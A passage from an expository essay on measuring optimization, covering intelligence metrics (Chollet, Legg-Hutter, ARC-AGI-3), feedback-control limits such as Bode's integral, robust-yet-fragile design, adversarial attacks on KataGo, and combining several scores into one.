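An improvement can even increase entropy. If a system always starts in the worst of 1,024 states and ends in one of the best 16 at random, its entropy rises from 0 to 4 bits, yet every possible result scores at least 6 bits of improbability. Touchette and Lloyd acknowledge that control requires more than low entropy and that other applications may need other quantities, such as distance from a target distribution. Delvenne and Sandberg later extended the bound to a more general class of cost functions, according to *Information-theoretic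 formulation of dynamical systems* (2021).

### Skill per unit of experience

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) also defines intelligence as a kind of efficiency, but measures what a system learns instead of what it achieves. A system is more intelligent if it acquires more skill, over some range of tasks, from the same experience and prior knowledge. The definition also accounts for how much the tasks differ from what the system has already encountered. Chollet takes experience and prior knowledge into account because unlimited amounts of either can produce great skill in a system that can't adapt to anything new.

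Suppose one program gains 1,500 chess rating points from 1,000 games, and another gains 2,500 points from 10 million games. The second program is the stronger player, but the first gained 1.5 points per game and the second only 0.00025. If experts had built thousands of openings into the first program, that knowledge would count against it.

Comparing built-in openings with games played requires a common unit. Chollet uses algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of programs, as *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence in humans and machines* (2022) explains. This is more principled than adding up games and openings, but the score still depends on which resources are counted. Chollet doesn't count computation, so a program could compute for a year after each game without penalty. A speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence*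 (2024) doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning, though he accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence.

Chollet co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI systems on unfamiliar puzzles. In its newest benchmark, systems play games without being told the rules or the goal. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) considers data, time, computation and risk as possible resources, but uses the number of actions in the game to stand for all of them. For each completed level, *VISTA* (2026) gives the formula

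score = the smaller of 1.15 and (human actions ÷ system's actions)²

The human figure is the median number of actions taken by first-time players who completed the level. A system that takes twice as many actions gets a quarter of the credit. The score does not count reasoning between actions, so a system that thinks for an hour before each of ten moves scores higher than one that makes twenty moves immediately.

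ARC Prize reports score and cost separately, which avoids having to decide how many dollars a percentage point is worth. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots score against cost per task and shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. For an earlier benchmark, ARC-AGI-2, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) gives the best competition result as 24% at $0.20 per task.

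## Is working in many environments the same as serving many goals?

Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills over a range of tasks. That range can be wide because the system works in many environments or because it can pursue many goals. Suppose robot P can only clean floors, but can do so in a warehouse, house, hospital or ship. Robot Q can clean, carry boxes, sort parcels and guard doors, but only in the warehouse.

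| | Clean | Carry | Sort | Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | P, Q | Q | Q | Q |
| House | P | | | |
| Hospital | P | | | |
| Ship | P | | | |

Each robot fills 4 of the 16 cells, so they tie if we simply count cells. But counting cells gives them all the same weight, which is as much a choice as any other. Suppose instead that each environment and each goal gets a share of importance, that the shares of the environments add up to 1, and that those of the goals do too. If a cell's weight is the product of its two shares, then

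P's score = share of cleaning

Q's score = share of the warehouse

The warehouse's owner might give the warehouse a share of 0.97 and each of the four goals a share of 0.25, so that Q scores 0.97 and P scores 0.25. The scores would be reversed for a cleaning company that gives cleaning a share of 0.97 and each building a share of 0.25.

The tie also depends on how finely we divide the grid. If the warehouse by day and the warehouse by night count as two environments, Q fills 8 of 20 cells and P fills 5. If sweeping and mopping count as two goals instead, P fills 8 and Q fills 5. Scores that don't add up cells are no more neutral, since P wins four to one if we count the environments where a robot achieves anything, and Q wins four to one if we count the goals it achieves anywhere.

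A reader of Flint's essay on robust convergence proposes defining a task as an environment and a target set, and measuring generality by how many tasks a system can solve, how diverse they are, and how well it solves them. Each cell of the grid is one task. The proposal still needs a rule for deciding whether a new building or a new job adds more diversity.

### One score for all environments

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter propose a general choice of weights in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and measure it by

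Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the system's policy and μ is an environment. The sum runs over every environment that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the system's expected total reward in μ. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ, written for a chosen computer called the reference machine. Each additional bit halves the environment's weight. Equal weights are impossible because there are infinitely many environments.

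The formula has no symbol for a goal. An environment sends the system observations and rewards, and the goal is whatever earns the rewards. The environment also determines how much an early reward is worth, because the formula caps total reward instead of using a discount factor. A warehouse that rewards cleaning and the same warehouse with rewards for sorting are therefore two different environments, and the grid becomes a list of sixteen environments. You can't tell from a high total whether a system resembles P or Q.

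The weights still favour one robot over the other. Suppose the program for a cell consists of a description of the building and a description of the goal, and each robot earns a total reward of 1 in its own cells and 0 elsewhere. If the warehouse takes 10 bits, every other building 15 and every goal 5, Q's four cells have almost four times the total weight of P's. If every building takes 10 bits, cleaning 5 and every other goal 10, P's cells have almost four times the weight of Q's. (Real buildings would take far more bits, but only the differences matter here.)

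Q may also lose points because it has to work out its job from the rewards. If it normally follows spoken instructions, that ability doesn't help in an environment where it is rewarded only for sorting parcels and nobody tells it to sort them.

Legg and Hutter expect the chess computer Deep Blue to score very low on their measure, since it earns almost no reward outside chess. A much simpler program would score higher by keeping a table of which actions have brought rewards after which observations, and usually choosing the best one so far. The simple program would lose every game of chess, but ranking it above Deep Blue makes sense for a measure of breadth.

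### Choosing the reference machine

Like the universal prior, these weights depend on the choice of machine, and a difference of 20 bits in K(μ) changes a weight by a factor of about a million. *Universal Intelligence* acknowledges that this can change the ranking of agents, but says the effect would probably be minor for highly intelligent systems if the machine is simple.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how large the effect can be. AIXI is a theoretical agent that maximizes expected reward under the weights of a given reference machine, so it gets the highest possible score on that machine. An environment could give no further reward after AIXI's first action, but the maximum reward after any other first action. Some other reference machine can describe this environment so briefly that the environment gets 99.9% of the total weight. Measured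 with that machine, AIXI scores at most 0.001, while any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999.

Any policy that a computer can carry out, including doing nothing, can also score as close to the maximum as we like if we choose the right machine.

Leike and Hutter acknowledge that these machines are artificial, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. One attempt compared machines by how long a program each needs to imitate the others and looked for a stable set of weights, but no such set exists. If we required the machine to be easy to simulate on some standard machine, we would still have to choose the standard machine. Reversing the order of P and Q doesn't require an exotic machine, since differences of five bits were enough.

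One could avoid weights by ranking one system above another only if the first does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that no system then ranks above any other. Whenever two systems choose different actions in the same situation, some environment gives the maximum reward from then on for one choice and nothing for the other.

Using simplicity to set the weights is also disputed. Legg and Hutter appeal to Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their focus on performance in many environments but rejects this appeal. That rejection seems right for a measure of breadth. Occam's razor may help a robot guess what kind of building it is in, but a hospital buying a robot cares about how well it performs in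 hospitals, regardless of how many bits it takes to describe a hospital.

### Giving everything equal weight

When there are finitely many possibilities, a score can weight them all equally, but this can make the score useless. David Wolpert and William Macready's no-free-lunch theorems (1997), cited in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (2020), show that if all possible functions on a finite set of options count equally, any two search methods that never try the same option twice perform equally well on average.

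Suppose each of four boxes either contains a prize or is empty, and all 16 arrangements have equal weight. A method opens two boxes and can use what it finds in the first to choose the second. Every such method finds at least one prize in 12 of the 16 arrangements, because opening one box gives no information about the others.

*Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) considers the case where simple functions get more weight, which makes some search methods do better than others. A breadth score can therefore rank search methods only if it favours some functions over others.

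The theorems don't imply that P and Q must tie, since the grid contains only sixteen selected tasks. They also assume that a method has no advance information about which function it faces, whereas a system that serves many goals usually has its goal specified in advance. A player who can always put the ball in whichever slot somebody names on the eight-slot wheel succeeds for all eight goals, while a wheel that slopes toward slot 7 succeeds for only one. Weighting goals equally can therefore distinguish between systems even when weighting unknown environments equally can't.

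### Giving a system a new goal

Flint calls a system retargetable if a microscopic change can give it a different target set while it remains an optimizing system. Changing a few memory cells in a robot can make it carry a vase to a different place. No comparable change to a ball in a valley would make it roll somewhere else. A tree is between the robot and the ball, because giving its leaves a different shape would require changing the genetic code in all its cells at once.

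Retargetability concerns how small a change is needed to give a system a new goal, so it doesn't by itself measure how many goals the system could serve. The program that computes the square root of two is easy to retarget, since replacing the 2 in its function with a 3 makes it compute the square root of three. But it will only ever find roots. Q might need a week of reprogramming for each new job and still be able to do many more jobs.

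Another reader of Flint's essay notes that it is often easier to retarget an agent by changing its sensors than by changing its actuators, the parts through which it acts. If a thermostat's dial is at 20 °C and someone makes its sensor read two degrees too low, it will keep the room at 22 °C, just as if someone had turned the dial to 22. Whether the thermostat now has a new goal or a new environment depends on whether the sensor counts as part of the thermostat, so the rows and columns of the grid depend on where the analyst draws that boundary.

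In 2020, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger proposed looking at how optimization power varies across utility functions. If its standard deviation is small, no goal has much of an advantage over the others. In a comment on the proposal, Kosoy suggested correcting each score for the length of the utility function's description, as her definition of goal-directed intelligence does, and Hubinger agreed.

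Suppose a planning method takes 100 bits to program, plus the bits needed to describe its goal, and works equally well for three goals that take 10, 20 and 30 bits to describe. With a universal prior as the baseline, the scores are about 110, 120 and 130 bits, which have a standard deviation of 8.2. This spread comes entirely from writing the goals into the programs. The correction subtracts the length of each goal's description, which leaves about 100 bits in every case and no spread.

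Another participant doubts that the original spread is a problem, because a program with one goal written into it doesn't serve other goals, even if somebody could easily rewrite it. This objection is fair when scoring a finished program, but Kosoy's correction makes sense when scoring the method that produces such programs.

A small spread across goals doesn't show that a system serves any of them well. A system that gets 0 bits for each of four goals has no spread, while one that gets 10, 10, 10 and 2 bits has a standard deviation of about 3.5 and does better on every goal. The spread therefore needs to appear alongside the average.

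### Breadth and difficulty

Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, separate generality from capability. Any system with limited resources will fail at some tasks, so they define generality as comprehensive performance up to some level of difficulty. A system's generality then depends on how its successes are distributed across easy and hard tasks.

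Suppose a test has ten tasks at each of ten levels of difficulty. One system solves all the tasks at levels 1 to 5 and none above. Another solves half the tasks at every level. Both solve 50 of 100, but the first is more general because its failures are due to difficulty alone, while the second fails half of even the easiest tasks.

By this standard, either robot in the grid could be the more general one. If P's four cells are the easiest of the sixteen, P is as general as a robot of its capability can be, even though it has only one goal. The same holds for Q if its four cells are the easiest. These measures require a scale of difficulty but not a population of systems to compare, unlike the general factors that psychologists extract from many people's test scores. The length of an environment's description can't be that scale. *Universal Intelligence* describes an extremely complex environment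 that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does, which makes it as easy as any environment can be.

### What the two kinds of breadth require a system to know

Two theorems are about what a system must have learned if it succeeds very broadly. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, the environment changes and the utility function stays the same. An experimenter can fix, shift or reverse a variable, or randomize between such changes. The agent knows which change has occurred but gets no new training. Its expected utility must always stay within a small margin of the best possible.

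Richens and Everitt prove that, for almost all tasks of this type, the agent's decisions determine an approximate causal model of the environment. For every variable that influences the utility, the model specifies which other variables affect it and with what probabilities. The model is exact if the agent is always optimal. A larger margin makes the probabilities less accurate and can hide weak causal links. The proof assumes that the best decision depends on the environment and that the decision doesn't affect the environment, as when a doctor sorts patients by risk without treating them.

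*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) instead varies the goal. The environment has finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the full state and knows its goal, which may be a sequence of up to n steps or a choice between such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

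The proof uses the agent's choices between incompatible goals. Suppose pulling a lever sometimes opens a door. The agent can aim either for the door to open at most k times in 100 pulls or for it to open more than k times. If the door opens on 30% of pulls, an ideal agent will switch from one option to the other when k is about 30. Someone who varies k and watches the agent's choices can therefore estimate the probability. For a transition with true probability P, the error is at most

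√(2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

With P = 0.5, n = 101 and δ = 0.2, the error is at most 0.08. For an agent that does only a tenth as well as the best possible, δ is 0.9 and the limit rises to 0.22, but increasing n to 10,001 lowers it to 0.02. Rare events are harder to estimate accurately. If P is 0.001, with n = 101 and δ = 0.2, the limit is 0.005, which is five times P.

Richens and colleagues also tested the idea in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All their agents failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's condition. The average error of the recovered models was still low, and it fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

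| | *Robust agents learn causal world models* | Richens and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The environment | The goal |
| What stays fixed | The utility function | The environment |
| The agent's actions | Don't affect the environment | Affect the environment |
| What its policy determines | Causes and probabilities of everything that influences the utility | Probability of each next state, given the current state and action |

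The length of the goals matters more for this theorem than their number. The proof needs only n suitably chosen goals. An agent that is optimal for every goal it must achieve with its next move needn't contain a model. Its choices may show which action is more likely to work, but they can't narrow down how likely any particular transition is. A system can therefore serve many short-term goals without the knowledge that a few long ones would require.

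Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals. Suppose a lamp and a fan always go on together, and pressing a button turns them on 90% of the time. An agent that knows this can pursue any goal involving them. But if somebody unscrews the bulb, the agent needs to know whether the lamp controls the fan or the fan controls the lamp, which it can't tell from the probabilities it has learned because they are the same in both cases.

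The example shows that Q's kind of breadth doesn't guarantee P's. It's less clear whether P's guarantees Q's. The causal model covers only variables that influence P's utility. If the addresses on the parcels don't affect how well cleaning goes, P needn't know anything about them, but Q needs them to sort. The agent's actions also affect the environment in only one of the two theorems, although Richens and Everitt expect their result to extend to the other kind of task. Their theorem also requires far more changes than four buildings provide.

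Even complete knowledge wouldn't make P serve other goals. Both theorems show that someone could extract a model from an agent's policy, not that the agent uses the model to plan. A cleaning robot whose behaviour contains all the information needed for sorting parcels would still only clean. A system can therefore work in many environments without serving many goals, even when both require some of the same knowledge.

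Later work relaxes some of the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the state. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) argues that general agents can't perform uniformly well on all tasks, and replaces the single guarantee with a separate one for each transition. The better an agent does at goals that isolate a transition, the more accurate its model of that transition must be. Separate guarantees suit uneven systems like Q, which may have an excellent model of lifting a box but a poor model of dropping one.

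## Does better performance cost robustness?

The robot that moves a ball to the bottom of a valley can get past barriers that would stop a ball rolling on its own, but a single fault in its memory can make it carry the ball uphill. Engineers and biologists know many systems like this, and some have argued that improving a system's performance generally makes it more fragile in some other respect. The most precise version of this claim comes from control theory, the mathematics of steering systems such as aircraft.

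### What feedback can't suppress

A controller that uses feedback measures how far a system is from its target and pushes it back toward that target. Engineers describe the result with the sensitivity function S, the ratio of the error with feedback to the error without it. If S is 0.1 for some disturbance, feedback cuts the error to a tenth, and if S is 2, feedback doubles it.

Feedback can make an error worse because corrections arrive late. Someone in a shower with slow pipes feels cold and turns up the heat, but the hotter water arrives after the cold spell has passed. The harm depends on how quickly the disturbance varies, so S depends on frequency:

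S = 1 ÷ (1 + L)

Here L is the correction divided by the remaining error. If the correction is nine times the error, S is 0.1. If the correction is half the error but arrives half a cycle late, it pushes the wrong way, so L is −0.5 and S is 2. At L = −1, the error sustains itself and the system is on the edge of instability. L's distance from −1 is 1 ÷ |S|, so a high peak in S also means a small mistake in the designer's model could make the system unstable.

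Hendrik Bode, who worked on feedback amplifiers, showed that feedback can't reduce errors at every frequency. Grauer, in *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, gives a form of his rule that also covers unstable systems:

∫₀^∞ ln|S| dω = π × (sum of the real parts of the unstable poles)

The frequency ω is in radians per second, so a disturbance at 1 rad/s completes a cycle every 6.3 seconds. A real unstable pole is the rate at which a deviation grows if nothing corrects it. With a pole at 1 rad/s, the deviation becomes 2.7 times as large every second. If the uncontrolled system is stable, the right side is zero.

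Suppose a controller for a stable system cuts disturbances to a tenth at all frequencies from 0 to 1 rad/s. This contributes ln 0.1, or −2.30, to the integral, so other frequencies must contribute +2.30. If the frequencies from 1 to 11 rad/s contribute all of it, ln|S| averages 0.23 there, so feedback amplifies disturbances by an average factor of about 1.26. With an unstable pole at 1 rad/s, these frequencies must contribute a further π, which raises the factor to 1.72. The table gives these average factors (geometric means) for wider and narrower ranges.

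| Range that absorbs the cost | Stable system | Unstable pole at 1 rad/s |
|---|---|---|
| Next 2 rad/s | 3.16 | 15.2 |
| Next 10 rad/s | 1.26 | 1.72 |
| Next 100 rad/s | 1.02 | 1.06 |

Engineers call this the waterbed effect, because pushing down on one part of a waterbed raises another. But the last row shows that the rule alone doesn't force S to have a high peak. A controller that works at very high frequencies can spread the increase in S over so many frequencies that it hardly matters at any one of them. The rule becomes a serious limit when slow actuators or flexible structures narrow the usable range of frequencies.

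This form of the rule applies to linear systems that have one input and one output, behave the same way over time, and are stable with the controller running. Extensions cover several inputs and outputs, time delays and other cases. This form also requires L to shrink at least as fast as 1/ω² at high frequencies. If L shrinks only as 1/ω, as in the idealized case L = k ÷ (iω) with positive k, |S| is below 1 at every frequency, so feedback doesn't amplify disturbances at any frequency. Feedback also makes this idealized system faster. *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints* (Emami-Naeini and de Roover, 2019) fits this result, since it relates the integral to the difference in speed between the system with feedback and without it. Real hardware usually adds further delays, so designers can't rely on this exception.

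The X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings, had an unstable pole at about 6 rad/s. In a lecture on the limits of feedback, Stein (1989), in *Respect the Unstable*, estimated how robust its controller could be. As Grauer explains, the estimate assumes good performance up to about 3 rad/s and useful control up to 40 rad/s. With a simplified shape for S, Bode's rule then gives

peak of S = exp((π × 6 + 3) ÷ 40) = 1.73

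For a stable aircraft with the same two bandwidths, the peak would be 1.08. The military usually required a phase margin of 45 degrees, so the controller had to tolerate an extra delay of an eighth of a cycle at a certain frequency. Only a peak of 1.31 or less guarantees this. Stein recalled that the design teams argued for years about what one team or another was doing wrong, when a short calculation would have shown them that the problem was the aircraft.

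The calculation is only a rough guide. Grauer examined detailed models of the X-29 and found peaks of 2.0 and 2.7 for poles just above 5 rad/s, where Stein's formula gives about 1.6. Grauer considers the method useful for understanding the limits of a design but too imprecise to replace ordinary robustness tests.

### The best average and the missing margin

Bode's rule applies to all controllers, good or bad, but a result by John Doyle concerns linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) controllers, which are optimal by a particular measure. An LQG controller minimizes the average weighted sum of squared errors and squared control effort in a linear system with bell-curve noise. The system's full state can't be measured directly, so the controller estimates it from noisy measurements.

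Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, showed that LQG controllers, which rely on estimates, have no guaranteed safety margins. Engineers already knew that a similar controller with full information stays stable even if its actuator has half or twice the strength that the model assumes.

Doyle proved this with a system that has only two state variables. Suppose the actuator's real strength is m times what the model assumes. The system becomes unstable if m is greater than

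1 + 1 ÷ (d × f)

where d = 2 + √(4 + σ) and f = 2 + √(4 + q). Here σ is the strength of the noise that disturbs the system, and q is the weight of errors relative to control effort in the cost. If σ and q are both 1, an actuator that is 6% too strong makes the system unstable. If both are 10,000, an excess of 0.01% is enough.

The controller is still optimal, because the quantity it minimizes is an average over random noise in a model where m is always exactly 1. What would happen at m = 1.06 doesn't affect that average, so the average doesn't measure how much error in the model a controller can tolerate.

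An LQG controller can be robust, but designers have to test each one. Doyle suggested that they could often improve robustness by giving up some optimality, for example by designing the estimator for fictitious noise.

### A forest tuned to its sparks

*Highly Optimized Tolerance* (Carlson and Doyle, 1999) proposes that design and evolution often produce systems that cope very well with expected disturbances and very badly with unexpected ones. Its main example is a forest on a grid, where each cell is empty or holds a tree. A spark lands on one cell, and if it hits a tree, the fire burns that tree and every tree connected to it by a chain of neighbouring trees. The yield is the average share of cells that still have trees after the spark.

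If a forester plants trees at random, adding more raises the yield only up to a critical density. Beyond it, many of the trees form one huge connected cluster that a single spark can burn down. A forester who knows where sparks usually land can do much better. Carlson and Doyle concentrated the sparks near one corner of a 32-by-32 grid and added trees one at a time, always in the cell that gave the highest expected yield. This raised the yield above 0.9. The forest had many small patches where sparks were common and larger patches where they were rare, separated by rows of empty cells that served as firebreaks.

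Suppose a simpler forest has 10,000 trees, and the 1,000 near a road attract 90% of the sparks. Firebreaks can divide the forest into 20 patches, and each spark burns one patch. The table shows how the average number of trees burned changes when the sparks move.

| Layout | Sparks as expected | Sparks spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| 20 patches of 500 | 500 | 500 |
| 10 patches of 100 near the road, 10 of 900 elsewhere | 180 | 820 |
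| 8 patches of 125 near the road, 12 of 750 elsewhere | 188 | 688 |

The second layout does best against the expected sparks and worst when the sparks are more spread out. Carlson and Doyle's forest is also very sensitive to design flaws, since a single tree in a firebreak lets the fire through, whereas one extra tree in a random forest rarely matters. Similarly, water in a smooth, straight pipe can flow without turbulence under conditions that would cause it in a rough, twisting one, but the flow is then extremely sensitive to small vibrations or roughness in the wall. *A Test of Highly Optimized Tolerance Reveals Fragile Cell-Cycle Mechanisms* (Nayak, Salim and colleagues, 2008) uses a common phrase for such systems, "robust yet fragile".

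The third layout burns about 8 more trees than the second under the expected sparks but about 130 fewer when the sparks spread out. Near the peak of a smooth curve, a small step to the side barely lowers performance, while the damage from unexpected sparks can still fall steadily. The first gains in robustness therefore often require giving up very little performance.

Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, found something similar for a forester who gives extra weight to large losses. On a 128-by-128 grid, the best layout had a yield of 0.904. Two layouts designed to be more cautious had yields of 0.900 and 0.888, but made large fires much rarer and ruled out the loss of the whole forest. Newman and colleagues conjecture that such layouts would also cope better with faulty firebreaks and changes in where sparks land, because their largest patches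 are smaller. They warn that caution could reduce yield more in other models.

### How far does the pattern extend?

Carlson and Doyle stress that their model doesn't realistically represent any specific system. It also predicts too few large fires relative to small ones. Newman and colleagues calculate that fires above a given size should become 2.8 times rarer in the model each time that size doubles. In real forests, they become only about 1.4 times rarer. Both figures describe power laws, in which frequency falls as a fixed power of size. *Re-inventing Willis* objects that a more general model by Carlson and Doyle produces a power law only by assuming three others.

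These criticisms weaken the model as an explanation of real fires, but they don't affect the argument about fragility. Carlson and Doyle themselves call power laws the least important feature of such systems, and the forest by the road is fragile even without a power law.

Biology provides an example closer to Bode's rule. In glycolysis, cells break down sugar to make ATP, the molecule that supplies them with energy. Glycolysis uses two molecules of ATP for every four it makes. If ATP runs low, glycolysis can slow down just when the cell needs more, so the cell has to regulate it by feedback. Chandra, Buzi and Doyle (2011) argue in *Glycolytic Oscillations and Limits on Robust Efficiency* that the oscillations seen in yeast are a side effect of a trade-off between robustness and efficiency, and serve no purpose of their own. Cells could reduce the oscillations by making more enzymes, but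 making enzymes takes resources.

Pasqualetti, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Fragility Limits Performance in Complex Networks*, find a trade-off in networks with linear dynamics. Large networks of this type can withstand changes in the strength of their connections or respond efficiently to outside signals, but they can't do both as well as possible.

Nayak and colleagues provide less direct evidence. They analysed three models of the cell cycle, the process by which cells grow and divide, and found that its fragile mechanisms include targets of drugs in cancer trials. This suggests that fragility matters in practice, but it doesn't show that making these mechanisms more robust would make the cell worse at anything else.

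### Systems that can improve on both

Improving performance requires giving up robustness only at the frontier, where no available change improves one without worsening the other. Systems below the frontier can improve on both. One of Grauer's models of the X-29 had a phase margin, a measure of robustness, of 25.2 degrees once the model included delays from sensors and filters. Adding a lead network, which makes a controller respond to changes earlier, raised the margin to 39.2 degrees. It also raised the crossover frequency, a rough indicator of how fast the controller acts, from 7.6 to 9.1 rad/s.

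Bode's integral was about 9.59 in both versions, but the lead network spread it over a wider range of frequencies, up to about 40 rad/s instead of 16. Lead networks usually make a controller more sensitive to measurement noise, so a third quantity may have become worse.

Researchers have disputed whether accuracy and robustness conflict in image classifiers, which are programs that label pictures. Attackers can often fool a classifier by changing each pixel very slightly. Training on pictures altered this way makes classifiers more robust but has often lowered their accuracy on ordinary pictures. Tsipras and colleagues construct a case in which this loss is unavoidable in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019).

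Suppose a program must label objects "plus" or "minus". One strong clue is right 95% of the time, and an attacker can't change it. There are also thousands of weak clues, each right slightly more often than wrong. Together they are almost always right, but an attacker can make each of them wrong slightly more often than right. When the strong clue indicates "plus" and the weak clues together indicate "minus", the object is almost certainly a minus without an attacker, but probably a plus with one.

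The best guess for a given input therefore depends on whether the object is under attack. A classifier that labels 99% of ordinary objects correctly can label at most 19% correctly under attack. One that uses only the strong clue is right 95% of the time, with or without an attack.

Real pictures may not be like this. If pictures with different labels always differ by more than twice what an attacker can change, an altered picture could have come from only one label, so a classifier could in principle be both accurate and robust. People usually have little trouble with pictures that fool classifiers, which suggests that much of the conflict between accuracy and robustness comes from how classifiers learn.

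### A superhuman player with a blind spot

In Go, performance and robustness don't conflict in principle, because one player's gain is the other's loss. Perfect play guarantees the best result that a player can force against any opponent. A perfect player would therefore have no weakness to exploit, but real programs can be both very strong and very fragile.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. This adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings. It lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo often estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until just before the capture. Yet human amateurs can beat the adversary, and KataGo beats amateurs, so a single scale of playing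 strength can't predict all three results.

KataGo could become more robust without losing much strength. An earlier adversary won by tricking KataGo into passing too soon, which ended the game. Wang and colleagues added a rule against early passing, and that adversary then lost all 1,000 test games. With the rule, KataGo won about 46% of its games against the version without it, so the rule only slightly weakened its ordinary play. More search made KataGo both stronger and more robust. The ring adversary won 97% of its games when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move, but 72% when it used 10 million.

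These improvements didn't make KataGo fully robust. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- **Training on ring positions:** From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of its training games from such positions. A new adversary still won 56% of its games against the network from May 2024, even when KataGo used 65,536 search steps per move.
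- **Repeated rounds of attack and defence:** Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo and an adversary against each other for nine rounds. The last adversary won 42% of its games against the last KataGo at the same search setting.
- **A different network:** They replaced KataGo's usual type of neural network with a transformer, the type most language models use. It lost 78% of its games to a ring adversary, again at 65,536 search steps.

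The second defence did make attacks harder. A newly trained adversary beat the last version of KataGo in 81% of games when KataGo used 512 search steps per move, but in only 4% when it used 4,096.

Limited training creates a trade-off between ordinary strength and robustness that the rules of Go don't impose. Perfect play is out of reach, so each training game used on a rare attack leaves one fewer for teaching the program other things. KataGo's developers gave at most a few tenths of a percent of training games to special positions, partly to preserve its ordinary strength. In the nine-round defence, 18% of KataGo's training games were against an adversary, and Tseng and colleagues accepted that its ordinary play might get worse.

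KataGo has since become stronger. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports that KataGo's new transformer networks give significantly stronger analysis at almost the same speed and misread fewer complicated fights. By contrast, the transformer Tseng and colleagues trained was weaker than the older type of network for the same amount of computation. The announcement gives no results against ring attacks. Greater strength alone is little reason to expect the new networks to resist them, since KataGo was already superhuman when the first adversaries beat it.

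## Can the dimensions be combined into one number?

One can describe a system by a profile of separate scores instead of a single measure of optimization. Flint suggests scoring robustness, retargetability and duality, which is how clearly one can separate the part that optimizes from the part it works on. A robot that moves a vase has high duality, while a tree has low duality because no single part of it grows the rest.

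One reader of Flint's essay measures generality by the range of tasks a system can solve, and pairs it with performance, which depends on how quickly the system reaches the target set and how robust it is to disturbances. Flint liked this definition of generality but noted that someone has to write new coordinates into a robot's memory to make it put its vase somewhere else, so strictly speaking a different robot solves each task. He also wanted the robot to solve each task in a fairly wide range of environments.

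Neither list includes how improbable a result was or the resources it took. A fuller profile would have five scores, for strength, breadth, horizon, robustness and efficiency. Duality doesn't fit among them because more of it isn't better. Horizon has a similar problem, since a system with a poor model of the world often does better by planning less far ahead. For such dimensions, Hedden and Nebel (2024), in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, suggest scoring how close something is to the ideal amount.

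### Dominance

One profile dominates another if it is at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. Two different profiles are incomparable if neither dominates the other. Among the hypothetical systems A, B and C, which faced 1,024 possible outcomes, A got the most improbable result, B had the most impact and C was the most robust, so no two of them are comparable. C would dominate B if we ignored impact, which shows that adding a dimension can make comparable systems incomparable, though not the reverse.

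With five dimensions, dominance is rare unless the scores tend to rise together. If the five scores are independent and never tie, the chance that one random system beats another on all five is (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 32. The other system has the same chance, so only 1 random pair in 16 is comparable. The table also gives the share of comparable pairs when the scores follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.5 between every two dimensions.

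| Number of dimensions | Comparable pairs, independent scores | Comparable pairs, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 2 | 2 in 3 |
| 3 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 2 |
| 5 | 1 in 16 | 1 in 3 |
| 10 | 1 in 512 | 2 in 11 |

Dominance therefore doesn't help much with choosing a winner if the scores are independent. Among ten random systems with five independent scores, about eight on average are not dominated by any other.

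### What one number can't show

A scalarization is a rule that turns a profile into a single number. It can respect every case of dominance, as adding up the scores does, because raising any score raises the sum. But given any two numbers, either one is higher or they are equal, so a single number can't show that two systems are incomparable.

Giving incomparable systems the same number doesn't work either. The profile (2, 2) dominates (1, 1), so it should get a higher number. But (3, 0) is incomparable with both, so all three would get the same number.

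Hack, Braun and Gottwald (2021), in *Representing preorders with injective monotones*, give an example from information theory. One probability distribution is clearly more uncertain than another if we can get it by moving probability from likelier outcomes to less likely ones. By this standard, the distributions (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) can't be compared. Shannon entropy is higher for the first (1.37 bits against 1.36), but the Rényi entropy of order 2, another common measure, is higher for the second (1.25 bits against 1.18). Both entropies rank every clear case correctly, so we can't use those cases to choose between them.

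Hack and colleagues also show that, for a large class of orderings, every undominated option scores highest under some function that respects dominance. Choosing among undominated options therefore amounts to choosing a function.

### Sets of numbers that must agree

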